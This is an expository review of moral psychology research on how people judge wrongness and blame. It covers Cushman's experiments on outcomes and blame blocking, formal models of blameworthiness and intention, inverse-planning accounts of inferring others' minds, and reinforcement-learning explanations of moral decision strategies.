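Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008) provides the best-known evidence that people use different information for different judgements. It begins with two men who drive home drunk and lose control on an icy road. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine under Massachusetts law. The other hits a child and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Their behaviour seems equally wrong, yet few people would punish them equally.

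Cushman varied three facts in short stories to separate the influences on such judgements. In one story, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds it. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, she either believes the heat will burn it or doesn't, and the hand either gets burned or doesn't. This gives eight versions of the story. There were eight settings, making 64 stories, and each participant read one from each setting.

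Volunteers on a website rated the stories on seven-point scales, with 160 people answering each question. One group rated how wrong the behaviour was, another how much blame the agent deserved, a third whether the behaviour was permissible or forbidden, and a fourth how much punishment the agent deserved. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation between versions of a story came from each fact:

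| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether the hand got burned hardly affected judgements of wrongness or permissibility, but it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in judgements of blame and punishment. Blame fell more than wrongness did when Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, and rose more when she burned the hand by accident. The results for punishment also help to rule out the possibility that people were using "blame" to mean "cause", as when they blame the rain for a cancelled picnic.

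The percentages describe ratings averaged over many people, so they leave out most of the disagreement between individuals. They also depend on the stories, and a story in which the partner died might have given the outcome more influence. Belief is still the largest influence on blame, so blame and wrongness cannot be separated into a judgement of outcomes and a judgement of the mind. The rows for wrongness and permissibility are nearly identical, which suggests that people were making two kinds of judgement here rather than Malle's four.

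Later results are mixed. Malle cites one study that again found outcomes mattered more for blame than for wrongness, and another in which luck had similar, modest effects on both. He also points out that researchers usually ask how wrong the *behaviour* was but how much blame the *agent* deserves. He regards this difference as part of what the words mean rather than a flaw in the experiments. The question "How wrong was what happened?", for example, did not occur once in a collection of a billion words.

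### When someone else causes the harm

In a third experiment, Cushman changed the versions of the stories in which Jenny causes no harm. Her partner still lets go of the metal in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. Jenny's beliefs, desires and actions are the same as before, and she still hasn't burned anyone.

People blamed and punished the agent less than when her partner had escaped unhurt. Whether she caused the harm now accounted for 56% of the variation in blame and 36% in punishment, but only 6% in wrongness. Ratings of wrongness were also slightly lower than in the first experiment, but people relied on belief, desire and outcome in much the same way.

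Cushman then tested this odd result with a single story. A runner sprinkles poppy seeds on his rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival has a fatal allergy to them. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies from hazelnuts already in the salad. Of the 200 people who read each version, 19.5% gave the runner no prison time when the rival lived and 34.5% gave him none when the rival died. In a second sample, with 100 people per version, the figures were 16% and 45%. Among those who gave him prison time, the length of the sentence did not differ significantly between the versions.

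Cushman calls this blame blocking and explains it with two competing processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the agent's state of mind. When a death has another cause, the first process leads people to clear the runner and may stop them from considering his motives. When nobody dies, there is no harm to trace, so their judgement depends on the second process.

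A defender of the path model could explain the result without two processes. When someone has died, people may stop as soon as they learn that the runner didn't cause the death. When no one has died, the attempted poisoning is itself the bad event, and he certainly caused that. The experiments do not clearly favour either explanation. The prison result also comes from one pair of stories, and the text printed in the paper mistakenly gives the hazelnut allergy to the poisoner. If participants read that version, some may have been confused. The welding result does not have this problem, and Cushman found the same pattern across all eight settings.

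### How outcomes affect blame

Outcomes could also influence blame without a separate process for finding causes. The psychologist Mark Alicke suggests that people immediately disapprove of a bad event, then exaggerate the agent's control over it to justify the blame they already want to assign. If he is right, the path model's sequence of questions is partly a rationalisation.

Guglielmo finds little support for this. In four studies, participants judged a man who killed an intruder in his home. The intruder turned out to be either a dangerous criminal or his daughter's boyfriend. Participants thought the man had been more negligent when the intruder was the boyfriend, and those who saw more negligence blamed him more. This indirect effect of the outcome on blame was significant in all four studies, with an average correlation of 0.42, while the direct effect was significant in only one,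 with an average of 0.17. The indirect effect could still reflect bias, but it may also be reasonable to suspect that someone who killed the wrong person had not taken enough care.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe argues instead that moral evaluation is part of how people understand intention. In his best-known experiment, a company chairman approves a profitable programme while saying he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally when the effect is bad, but not that he helped it intentionally when the effect is good. Guglielmo replies that indifference to a harm reveals more about someone than indifference to a benefit. When researchers made the chairman's attitudes in the two versions more alike, people judged harming and helping equally intentional.

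Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call this reasoning from outcomes to minds "backwards inference". It makes Cushman's results harder to interpret, because some of the effect of outcomes on blame could come from inferred carelessness or malice. The stories stated what Jenny believed and wanted, which leaves less room for such inferences but does not rule them out.

### Blameworthiness as a number

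The path model says which facts matter but not how much blame they add up to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a formula for one part of the calculation. It compares what someone did with something else they could have done:

δ = max(0, P(bad outcome if she acts) − P(bad outcome if she takes the alternative))

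Blameworthiness = δ × [N − max(0, cost of alternative − cost of act)] / N

The first line gives the extra risk she created, and the second reduces it when the alternative would have cost her more. N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes this reduction smaller. When there are several alternatives, her degree of blameworthiness is the highest of the resulting values.

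Suppose the driver reverses without looking, at no cost to herself and with a 30% chance of scraping the parked car. She could have got out to check, which would have cost her the equivalent of £2 in time and trouble and cut the risk to 5%. She could also have left the car and taken a £40 taxi, which would have removed the risk. With N set at £100, the two comparisons are:

| Alternative | Extra risk (δ) | Reduction for cost | Blameworthiness |
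|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out to check | 0.25 | × 0.98 | 0.245 |
| Taking a taxi | 0.30 | × 0.60 | 0.180 |

Her degree of blameworthiness is 0.245 because she failed to take an easy precaution. If N were £1,000, the taxi would count for 0.288 and checking for just under 0.25, so she would be most to blame for driving at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

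The same formula explains why we rarely blame a man for failing to give up his life for someone else. His sacrifice would have reduced the other person's chance of dying from 1 to 0, so δ is 1, but its cost is so close to N that almost no blame remains. The formula also calculates blame separately for each outcome. For example, six people are certain to die if nobody acts, and pulling a lever would give one of them an 80% chance of survival but wouldn't help the other five. Someone who doesn't pull the lever has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for that one person's death (if pulling it has no cost) and zero for each of the other deaths.

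Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes use the probabilities that the agent should have had, rather than the agent's own. For example, a drunk driver may sincerely think he is safe, or a doctor may not know of a drug's dangers because she was too lazy to read the warning.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner support the measure mainly with worked examples rather than people's ratings of blame. The driver scores 0.245 whether or not she hits the car, whereas Cushman's participants blamed people more when harm occurred. The measure also leaves out intention, so a driver who hopes to hit the car scores no higher than a careless one who creates the same risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat blameworthiness as only one component of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention. They define intention by a similar comparison, in which a person intends an outcome, roughly, if she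 would have acted differently had her act made no difference to it.

### What the shock task leaves out

The judgement task that Yu and colleagues used is a special case in which δ is always 1, because choosing the harmful option makes the extra shocks certain and choosing the helpful one rules them out. If the cost of helping is the money that the Decider would have given up, and N is £40, blameworthiness is 0.75 for a £10 profit and 0.5 for a £20 profit. Blame falls as profit rises, as in the blame regression. The number of shocks makes no difference, because the formula measures the chance of an outcome and not its severity. A full account of blame would need a separate weight for severity.

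Every Decider in the task also knew what the options were, chose freely and caused the shocks. Causation, knowledge, intention and preventability never varied, so a regression cannot estimate their effects. Even if money and shocks predict these ratings well, that does not show that the other influences are weak.

Researchers could test this with small changes to the task. Suppose a Decider accepts £10 to give a Receiver five shocks, but the machine breaks down and the Receiver feels nothing. The breakdown doesn't change the value the harmful option had when the Decider chose it. Cushman's results suggest that ratings of wrongness should barely change either, but blame should fall. In another version, the Decider chooses the harmful option only because someone has swapped the labels. A regression on money and shocks alone would predict the same blame as for a deliberate choice, whereas both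 the path model and Cushman's account predict much less.

### Adding intent and causation to the equation

Someone who favours a shared calculation could reply that the equation is merely incomplete. Researchers could add terms for what the agent believed, what the agent wanted and whether the agent caused the harm, then estimate a weight for each. Cushman's first experiment lends some support to this approach, because the influences of these factors on blame were almost perfectly additive. Interactions between desire and the other two factors were statistically significant but accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation. The equation would need at least one more term to fit his third experiment, in which beliefs mattered more when the agent had caused the harm. That interaction accounted for 5% of the variation in blame.

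With enough terms, such an equation could probably fit all of these results, but a good fit would support a shared calculation only if the new terms also had a role in choice. The term for belief does, because a person deciding whether to accept £10 for five shocks weighs the shocks she *expects* to cause. A judge applying the same calculation should therefore use that number rather than the number that occurred. The term for desire may also have a role, since someone who wants to hurt others will not count their pain against the offer. Belief and desire together account for 83% of the variation in judgements of wrongness, so a shared calculation could explain them fairly well.

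Blame, the judgement that Yu and colleagues measured, is harder to explain by the calculation behind choice. The runner with the poppy seeds makes the same decision in both versions of the story, with the same hopes and information. Nothing he could have weighed explains why more people let him off when his rival dies of something else. The outcome comes after the choice, so it can affect the judgement but not the choice. Anyone who adds the outcome to the equation therefore accepts that blame involves more than the calculation behind choice.

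Causation is less clear-cut because it may also matter to choice. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions mainly because they see the actions as more of a cause, and that this difference also appears in non-moral cases. If it comes from how people think about causes in general, they may think the same way when deciding what to do. Students' hyperaltruism disappeared when they faced losses, which hints at this if they saw sparing someone pain as helping rather than as avoiding harm. Choice and judgement would then share a way of reasoning about causes and of weighing harms and benefits, but blame would still depend on the actual outcome.

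Intention is also hard to reduce to one more number. *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (Cushman, 2015) describes it as a series of causal relations between a person's mental states, their actions and the results. An example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, shows why these relations matter. A climber holds a rope from which his companion is hanging. He knows that he could save himself by letting go, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. He wanted to be rid of the weight, knew what letting go would do, and caused the fall, but he did not drop his companion intentionally. Adding up separate scores for belief, desire, cause and outcome would make him look like a murderer, because each score would be high.

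Researchers could add a single term to the equation for whether the act was intentional, and it would then give the right result for the climber. But someone would first have to work out the term's value, which is a large part of judging him. Cushman's participants could read what Jenny believed and wanted, whereas the driver's neighbour has only a dent and an empty parking space as evidence.

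## The case that judgement begins with inference about the agent

The neighbour who finds a dent and an empty parking space cannot observe what the driver knew or wanted. According to several theories, he infers it from what he already knows about people. He has a rough idea of how someone with certain aims and beliefs will act, so he can reason from what she did to the aims and beliefs that would explain it. He then judges her at least partly on what he infers.

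Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict people's actions from their beliefs, goals and desires, from inverse models, which infer beliefs, goals and desires from actions. Inverse planning is an inverse model that assumes people choose actions that make sense to them. On this view, a judge needs the same calculation that people use to choose, but has to apply it with the agent's values instead of the judge's own. For example, a man who would shock a stranger for a small payment can still recognise that someone else wouldn't.

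### Running a choice backwards

The observer starts with a list of the kinds of person the agent might be and the probability of each. For each kind, he works out how likely that person would be to choose each available action. After the agent acts, the observer uses Bayesian updating to revise the probability of each kind. In the opening example, the neighbour assumed how often a considerate driver leaves a note, but here the observer calculates such figures from a model of choice.

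Suppose an observer thinks that a man's harm aversion (κ) is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and sees him refuse £4 for giving a stranger 4 shocks. With β at 0.5, the choice equation implies that he would refuse 23% of the time if his κ were 0.2 and 77% of the time if it were 0.8. The observer's belief that his κ is 0.8 therefore rises from 50% to 77%:

(0.5 × 0.77) / (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.23) = 0.77

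If he refuses the same offer again, her belief rises to 92%. How much she learns depends on how tempting the offer was:

| Offer refused | Chance of refusing if κ = 0.2 | Chance of refusing if κ = 0.8 | Belief in κ = 0.8 after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 for 4 shocks | 50% | 82% | 62% |
| £4 for 4 shocks | 23% | 77% | 77% |
| £10 for 4 shocks | 3% | 65% | 96% |

She also learns less if she thinks he chooses carelessly. With β at 0.1, refusing £4 raises her belief only to 56%.

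The same method works when the observer is unsure what the agent believed. Suppose the neighbour thinks the driver is equally likely to be considerate or careless, and equally likely to have noticed the scrape or missed it. A considerate driver who notices leaves a note 80% of the time, a careless one does so 20% of the time, and nobody leaves a note about a scrape they missed. If the driver leaves without a note, the probability that she is considerate falls from 50% to 40%. If a camera also shows her examining the damage first, it falls to 20%. The act and the harm are the same in both cases, but the footage rules out the innocent explanation that she missed the scrape.

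Researchers have extended the approach beyond beliefs and desires. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) lists models of how people infer what others feel, how much they value someone else's welfare, and whether a group is cooperating or competing.

### Separating an intended harm from a side effect

You can know what someone wanted and believed without knowing what they intended. Suppose you raise your hand and hit a woman who has just stood up. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) point out that people may judge you more harshly if you meant to hit her than if you were eager to answer a question.

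Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, offer a way to calculate whether an agent intended a result or only foresaw it. They represent a decision as a diagram of what the agent can do, what each action would cause and how much the agent values each result. The model finds the plan with the highest expected value and the results the agent would foresee from it. It then deletes one of those results from the diagram and finds the best plan again. If the best plan changes, the agent was acting for the sake of that result and so intended it. Otherwise, the result was a side effect.

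In the standard trolley case, an agent can throw a switch to divert a trolley from five people to a side track with one man on it. She would still throw the switch if the side track were empty, so the man's death is a side effect. She intends to save the five, because if they weren't there she would leave the switch alone to avoid the small penalty the model gives every action.

In another version, the side track loops back to the five, and the trolley will kill them unless it hits the man and stops. The plan works only if the trolley hits him, so the agent intends the collision. She doesn't intend his death, because the plan would still work if he survived. People find throwing the switch less permissible in this version, even though the numbers saved and killed are the same.

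This explanation depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. The explanation treats the collision and the death as separate results, and counts an intended collision as an intended harm. A modeller who drew them as a single result would conclude that the agent intended to kill the man.

The model evaluates whole plans, which matters when one action would look terrible by itself. Suppose the trolley is heading for one person, and the agent diverts it towards five. A second switch can send it onto an empty track before it reaches them. Throwing the first switch seems permissible only if the agent intends to throw the second. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on intuition for this case and give no ratings.

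The model also handles Davidson's climber, who loses his grip because the thought of letting go upsets him. He never chose to let go, so the fall was not part of any plan he had. But the model works only if the observer can tell a slip from a choice, which may be the hardest part of judging him.

### Combining intention and outcome

Observers usually don't know what an agent values, so the model infers values and intentions together. Suppose a man diverts a trolley away from two strangers and kills his own brother. He may believe that all lives count equally, or he may have wanted his brother dead. The observer weighs these explanations by how common she thinks each motive is.

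To test the model, the researchers asked 100 people online about a man called Hank, who throws the switch in each of 11 versions of the standard case. The tracks held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. For each version, participants judged, yes or no, whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to spare those on the main track. They also rated whether he thought all lives should count equally or only loved ones mattered.

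The model's prediction for permissibility is a weighted average:

Permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

Intention score = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − P(intended harm))))

Lives score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (lives saved − lives lost)))

Suppose Hank saves five people and kills one. The predicted permissibility of his action is 0.80 if an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that he intended harm, but 0.24 if she thinks the chance is 60%, even though the outcome is the same.

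Participants found the act more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer, and less permissible when it killed Hank's brother instead of a stranger. They were most likely to think Hank meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. In every version, though, they more often thought he acted to save than to kill.

The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, or 0.95 in a version with fewer adjustable parameters. The fit is close, but the researchers chose the parameter values to match these same answers, including one that makes a brother worth 30 strangers to someone who puts loved ones first. Each participant also judged both permissibility and intention, so some may have decided whether the act was permissible and then attributed a motive to match. Knobe's experiment with the company chairman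 suggests that people sometimes reason in this direction. The fit shows that the two kinds of answer are related as the model requires, but not which one comes first.

### Learning what others are worth

An observer can use inverse planning to infer how much an agent cares about other people, but she needs her own standard for how much the agent *should* care. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) suggest in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* that people acquire such a standard by inferring the standards of those around them.

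They describe a moral theory as a set of weights on other people's welfare. Person i values an outcome as follows:

Value = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ (α_ij × welfare of person j)

Here γ is how much i cares about others in general, and α_ij is the weight that i puts on person j. With only one other person and α set to 1, this has the same form as the choice equation in the shock task, with γ in place of κ.

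Because nobody could learn a separate weight for everyone they might meet, α_ij is the sum of the weights that i puts on each relationship she has with j, plus any special feeling for j as an individual. The relationships are kinship, membership of the same group, direct reciprocity (as between friends), indirect reciprocity (as between members of a cooperative community) and simply being a person. These five weights and a weight on self-interest add up to 1.

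Suppose a woman places a weight of 0.4 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.2 on her group, 0.1 on everyone and none on reciprocity. She would give up one unit of her own welfare if her sister, who belongs to the same group, gained more than about 1.1 units. An unrelated member of the group would have to gain more than 2.2 units, and an outsider more than 6.7.

A child infers other people's weights by inverse planning from the choices she sees. In a society of 20 people, she has to estimate 120 weights instead of 380 separate values, one for how much each person values each other person. She also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so she can learn about some members by watching others. In a simulation, the learner saw between 500 and 2,000 choices, mostly by her family and group. She quickly worked out their weights but remained unsure about outsiders'.

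The child then adjusts her own weights in two ways. She moves them towards those of people she values, starting with whoever looks after her. She also revises them to fit her attachments, as when a father who looks down on gay people learns that his own child is gay and comes to value gay people in general. Such revisions can produce values that nobody around her holds, and can also make her less generous. In the simulations, learners who came to hate a member of their own group put more weight on relatives and friends and less on everyone else.

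Yu and colleagues follow the usual order, starting with a person's own harm aversion and using it to explain whom she blames. This theory reverses that order, so she works out other people's values before she has settled her own. It has difficulty explaining hypocrisy, because the same weights produce both her choices and her judgements. The 2017 evidence comes entirely from simulations, which show that people *could* learn this way but not that they do. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, later fitted a related model to real people's answers about self-driving cars.

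### What an act reveals and what it changes

Judgements of responsibility allow a more direct test, because researchers can vary what an act reveals about the agent separately from the difference it makes. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018), in *Lucky or clever?*, began with a puzzle. Most theories predict that people hold others more responsible for unexpected actions, but an earlier study had found more credit for good outcomes that followed from the most sensible choice. They propose that credit depends on whether the action makes the observer expect more from the person in future:

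Responsibility = a + w₁ × (change in expected performance) + w₂ × (how pivotal the act was)

The constant a and the weights w₁ and w₂ convert the two quantities into ratings. An act is fully pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. If N other things would have had to change before the act became pivotal, its score is 1/(N + 1). When a candidate wins by five votes to two, each supporter's vote scores ½, because the result would have depended on that vote if one other supporter had switched sides.

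In the first experiment, 83 people judged either goalkeepers facing penalties or game-show contestants guessing where a two-coloured spinner would stop. Each goalkeeper knew which corner the striker preferred, and each contestant could see which colour was more likely. Goalkeepers and contestants who failed got more blame if they had chosen the less likely option. Goalkeepers who succeeded with that option got extra credit, but contestants who did so got less credit than those who had won with the safer guess. A goalkeeper who dives the unlikely way and saves the ball may have anticipated the shot, while a contestant who wins on the unlikely colour has probably just been lucky.

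The second experiment, with 82 new participants, described three types of player. Average players follow the odds, skilled ones can tell what is about to happen, and unskilled ones wrongly think they can. If the three types are equally common, the model gives a 63% chance that a goalkeeper is skilled after a save in a corner the striker picks 20% of the time, and a 48% chance after a save in a corner the striker picks 80% of the time. Once participants had heard that some contestants could foresee the spinner, they no longer gave clearly more credit for safe guesses. Those who saw an unlikely win as a sign of skill gave more credit for it, and those who doubted this gave less.

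This is good evidence that beliefs about the person affect credit, because the actions and outcomes were the same in both experiments. But the participants were judging skill rather than morality, and each act had only one agent. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) studied political committees, where several people share responsibility for a result.

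Forty people rated how surprising a member's vote was and how important it was to the result. A surprising vote, such as one against the member's own party, suggests a strong personal preference. A vote seemed more important when it was closer to being pivotal and when fewer members had voted the same way. Another 208 people then rated members' responsibility. In the 24 cases that both groups saw, surprise and importance together predicted responsibility with a correlation of 0.86. Because different people gave the two sets of ratings, nobody could have adjusted one to fit the other.

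However, these judgements depended far more on importance, or who made the difference, than on surprise. Across all 170 committees, a model with only the causal factors reached a correlation of 0.76. Adding surprise raised it to 0.77, while surprise alone reached 0.29. A statistical check of how well each model would predict new data still favoured including surprise, so it had some influence.

The researchers also asked about moral wrongness in further experiments with morally charged policies, such as bringing back corporal punishment in schools. Importance mattered more for responsibility, and surprise mattered more for wrongness. This fits Cushman's results for wrongness and blame. Inference about the agent therefore seems central to judging an act wrong, but only part of holding someone responsible for its results.

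### Acts as evidence of character

Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and Daniel Diermeier take a stronger position, the person-centred view. As Langenhoff and colleagues summarise it, people have a basic motive to find out whether others are caring, fair and trustworthy, because they have to decide whom to cooperate with, compete with or avoid. They therefore often attend more to what an act reveals about character than to its consequences or whether it broke a rule.

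The person-centred view goes beyond inverse planning. In the 2015 trolley model, an observer infers an agent's aims to evaluate the act, whereas in the person-centred view the act matters largely as evidence about the person. Suppose two drivers each dent a car and leave no note, but one of them checks for cameras before driving off. The repairs cost the same, but the driver who checked looks like someone who would do it again.

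The example doesn't separate the two theories, since checking for cameras also reveals what the driver was thinking at the time. A better test would use information about her character that has no bearing on this act. If the neighbour learns that she once returned a lost wallet and then thinks it less wrong that she drove off, her character may be affecting his judgement directly. Or he may have decided that such an honest person probably didn't notice the scrape. Researchers can rule out this second explanation only by telling people exactly what she knew and wanted.

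Alicke suggests that character influences judgement by distorting how observers assess the evidence. When two people do the same thing with the same bad result, observers may be more eager to blame the one with the worse reputation, and then exaggerate how much that person contributed to the result.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the law holds people responsible whatever they knew or intended. A dairy, for example, may have to compensate customers for contaminated milk even if it took every precaution. If ordinary people judge this way, judgement does not always depend on the agent's mind. Kupfer et al. treat the influence of inferred mental states as conditional. They also note that moral evaluation depends on the victim's mind, for example on whether the victim consented.

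A defender of the inference view can reply that deciding who should pay is different from deciding who did wrong. Someone may think the dairy should compensate its customers even though it did nothing wrong. A legislature might choose strict liability because intentions are hard to prove, even if it thinks they matter. The formula of Gerstenberg and colleagues can describe such cases if the weight on what the act reveals about the agent is set to zero.

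With this reply, the theory can still explain judgements of wrongness, but the reply implies that people can assign some kinds of responsibility without learning anything about the agent. It also doesn't explain why accidental harm increases blame, unless the accident makes people suspect carelessness.

### Judgements made in a second

Judgement can begin with inference about the agent even though people often condemn an act almost immediately. The inference involves considering several possible agents and what each would have done, but this can be quick and unconscious. People see at once that someone reaching towards a glass wants a drink, without listing other possible reasons. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite research in which even infants' reactions to helpful characters fit this kind of inference.

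The timings Malle collected partly support the reply, because the judgements that need more information about the agent take longer. But the fastest response, evaluating something as good or bad, may depend only on the event. If so, inference about the agent comes before judgements of wrongness and blame, but not before every moral reaction.

Most experiments cannot show whether people infer an agent's aim before they judge the act. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) points out that moral psychologists have traditionally used stories that state what the protagonist did and thought. Participants then have little left to infer. Researchers could instead show an ambiguous act, reveal the agent's aim at different moments and see whether people's verdicts change only after their beliefs about the aim do.

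### The cost of exact inference

To calculate this exactly, the observer would have to consider every combination of beliefs, desires and norms the agent might have, and solve the agent's planning problem for each. The 2015 trolley model avoids some of this work by sampling. A computer generates a random agent, calculates what that agent would do, and keeps the result only if it matches what the real agent did. If one in a hundred imaginary agents would act that way, the computer discards 99 of every 100 attempts. People surely don't imagine and reject that many agents each time they see someone drive off.

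Defenders usually answer that the model describes the conclusion people should reach, not the steps they take to reach it. They can appeal to resource rationality, discussed by Ho and Griffiths, which holds that people make the best decisions they can with limited time and mental effort. Observers might likewise make good inferences with little effort by considering only a few likely motives. General principles also reduce the effort needed, as the six weights do in the 2017 theory.

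Ho and Griffiths also recount that people systematically violate the classical rules of rational choice. This is less of a problem for inverse planning than it seems, because the theory requires only that observers *treat* other people as fairly sensible. But if researchers can blame any failed prediction on an unspecified mental shortcut, no result could count against the theory. They therefore need to say in advance which shortcuts people use and what mistakes these should cause. One possible shortcut is to reuse old verdicts. A neighbour who has seen many drivers leave without a note may condemn the next one without working out her aims.

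## The case that the main divisions lie between decision strategies

The driver can save effort by reusing an old answer, just as her neighbour can. If she has always left her number after a scrape, she may reach for a pen without thinking about the repair bill. On one view, the important differences in moral thinking lie between ways of reaching an answer, and people can use each of them both to choose and to judge:

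| Strategy | The driver choosing | The neighbour judging |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual value | Driving off feels bad because acts like it have gone badly before | Driving off seems bad to him for the same reason |
| Simulated consequences | She works out who will pay and how much | He works out what the owner will lose |
| Rules | She remembers that drivers must leave their number | He notices that she broke this rule |
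| Imagined agreement | She considers what she and the owner would settle on if they could talk | He considers whether the owner could have agreed to her leaving |

### From emotion and reason to two kinds of value

The main evidence for the dual-process theory is that most people would divert a trolley from five people towards one, but few would push a man off a footbridge to save five. According to the theory, reasoning leads people to favour saving the five in both cases, but an automatic emotional reaction inclines them against pushing the man.

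Fiery Cushman, who ran the experiments on wrongness and blame, saw two problems with this. Reasoning can't lead a person to favour five lives over one unless the person also cares about lives, so it depends on some feeling. The emotional reaction also depends on distinguishing a push from the throw of a switch, which takes a fair amount of information processing.

In 2013, Cushman and Molly Crockett each drew instead on research into reinforcement learning, or learning from reward and punishment. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) summarise the idea common to both accounts in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. A model-free system values an action by how well it has turned out on average, while a model-based system uses knowledge of how the world works to predict what the action will lead to now.

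Suppose a girl pushes another child three times, and each time the tears and the telling-off are worth −10 to her. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value she attaches to pushing falls from 0 to −2, then to −3.6 and −4.9. Pushing now seems bad to her in itself, and she can avoid it without remembering the tears or predicting new ones. This takes very little effort, but it is inflexible. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food sometimes keep pressing it when they are too full to want any.

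In the footbridge case, model-based valuation favours pushing because one death is better than five. Model-free valuation counts against it, because pushing keeps its old value of −4.9 however many people are on the track. Throwing a switch has rarely hurt anyone, so its model-free value is close to zero and does not count against saving the five.

Cushman uses the same idea to explain two other patterns. People condemn poisoning someone more than withholding the antidote, perhaps because learned values attach mainly to actions and only weakly to doing nothing. His work with Young had attributed this difference to causation, and both explanations could be partly right. People also object more to harm used as a means than as a side effect. Cushman suggests that model-free values can attach to mental steps, such as adopting a goal. Anyone who pushes the man has to adopt the goal of putting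 him in the trolley's path, and pursuing goals of that kind usually ends badly.

Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which people performed pretend violent acts, such as firing a fake gun at someone. Their blood vessels narrowed more than when they watched the same acts or made similar harmless movements. This narrowing is a sign of aversion, and since they knew that nobody would be hurt, they seem to have been reacting to the act itself.

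Cushman also describes studies that link this aversion to judgements of other people. Participants rated how upset they would be if they stabbed a fellow actor with a stage knife, and if they saw a footballer break his leg. Those more upset by the harmless stabbing were more likely to condemn others for sacrificing one person to save several, even when two years separated the two tasks. Distress about the broken leg predicted these judgements weakly or not at all. This suggests that people judge others partly by how they would feel about doing the same thing, although a correlation can't show that the feeling causes the judgement.

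The theory has gaps, some of which Cushman points out. Hardly anyone has shot a person or pushed one off a bridge, so the values must come partly from films, warnings and other people's experiences. The aversion to incest between siblings seems at least partly innate. Explicit rules are also hard for the theory to explain, because someone who refuses pork is following a rule about an action, but may be deliberately recalling that rule. Cushman also left a prediction for others to test. If typical harms have the worst learned values, shoving a man off the bridge by hand should seem worse than knocking him off with one's backside, even with equal force.

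### Learning which strategy to trust

If people have several strategies, they need a way to select one. Maier and colleagues propose that people learn which to use from the results of their earlier decisions. Someone who breaks a promise for good reasons and regrets it may become warier of breaking promises, and also of overriding rules in general. The researchers call this second kind of learning metacognitive, because it is about how to decide.

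On this view, decision strategies are distinct from the ethical theories that psychologists often attach to them. A person can care only about consequences and still follow rules, because weighing costs and benefits can go wrong. In the play *Terror*, a pilot shoots down a hijacked airliner with 164 people on board to protect 70,000 in a stadium. His arithmetic is correct, but the passengers might have overpowered the hijackers if he had waited.

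In the experiments, participants faced 13 dilemmas based on real events and read what happened after each decision. In one, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen with fear or cold is blocking a rope ladder. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the people below him escape. For one randomly chosen group, cost–benefit reasoning always led to the better result, so pushing the man saved everyone else. For the other group, following the rule always led to the better result. If they pushed him, the ladder fell with him and everyone drowned, but if they left him alone, he stumbled off and the rest escaped.

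In eight of the dilemmas, including this one, the proposed act broke a rule. In the other five, the proposed act, such as quitting a job that involves experiments on animals, followed a rule. Including both kinds let the researchers distinguish learning about strategies from learning simply to act or not to act.

They built two models of learning about strategies. In the model-free version, each strategy has a value. The participant rates each outcome from −1 (extremely bad) to 1 (extremely good), and the prediction error is this rating minus the strategy's value.

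Suppose cost–benefit reasoning and rule-following both start with a value of 0. A woman uses cost–benefit reasoning and rates the result 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of cost–benefit reasoning rises to 0.18, then to 0.31 after a second result rated 0.6. Under the softmax rule with β = 2, her chance of using cost–benefit reasoning rises from 50% to 59% and then to 65%.

The model-based version estimates how likely each strategy is to produce a good outcome:

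Estimated chance of a good outcome = (a + good outcomes) / (2a + all outcomes)

The number *a* measures how firmly the person initially believed that good and bad outcomes were equally likely. After three good outcomes and no bad ones, the estimated chance of a good outcome is 71% if *a* is 2 but only 57% if *a* is 10. "Model-based" here describes how people learn about strategies, so someone could learn in a model-based way that following rules without calculating works well.

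In the first experiment, the share of participants choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% in the first dilemma to 68% in the last when that strategy succeeded. When rules succeeded, it fell from 56% to 44%. The researchers then measured how far participants endorsed harming some people for the greater good. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations (d), and the percentage of participants whose choices fitted learning about strategies better than learning about actions or no learning:

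| Experiment | Participants | Difference in endorsing harm (d) | Strategy learners when cost–benefit reasoning succeeded | Strategy learners when rules succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | 0.56 | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| 2 | 380 | 0.42 | 89% | 28% |
| 3 | 834 | 0.52 | 93% | 36% |
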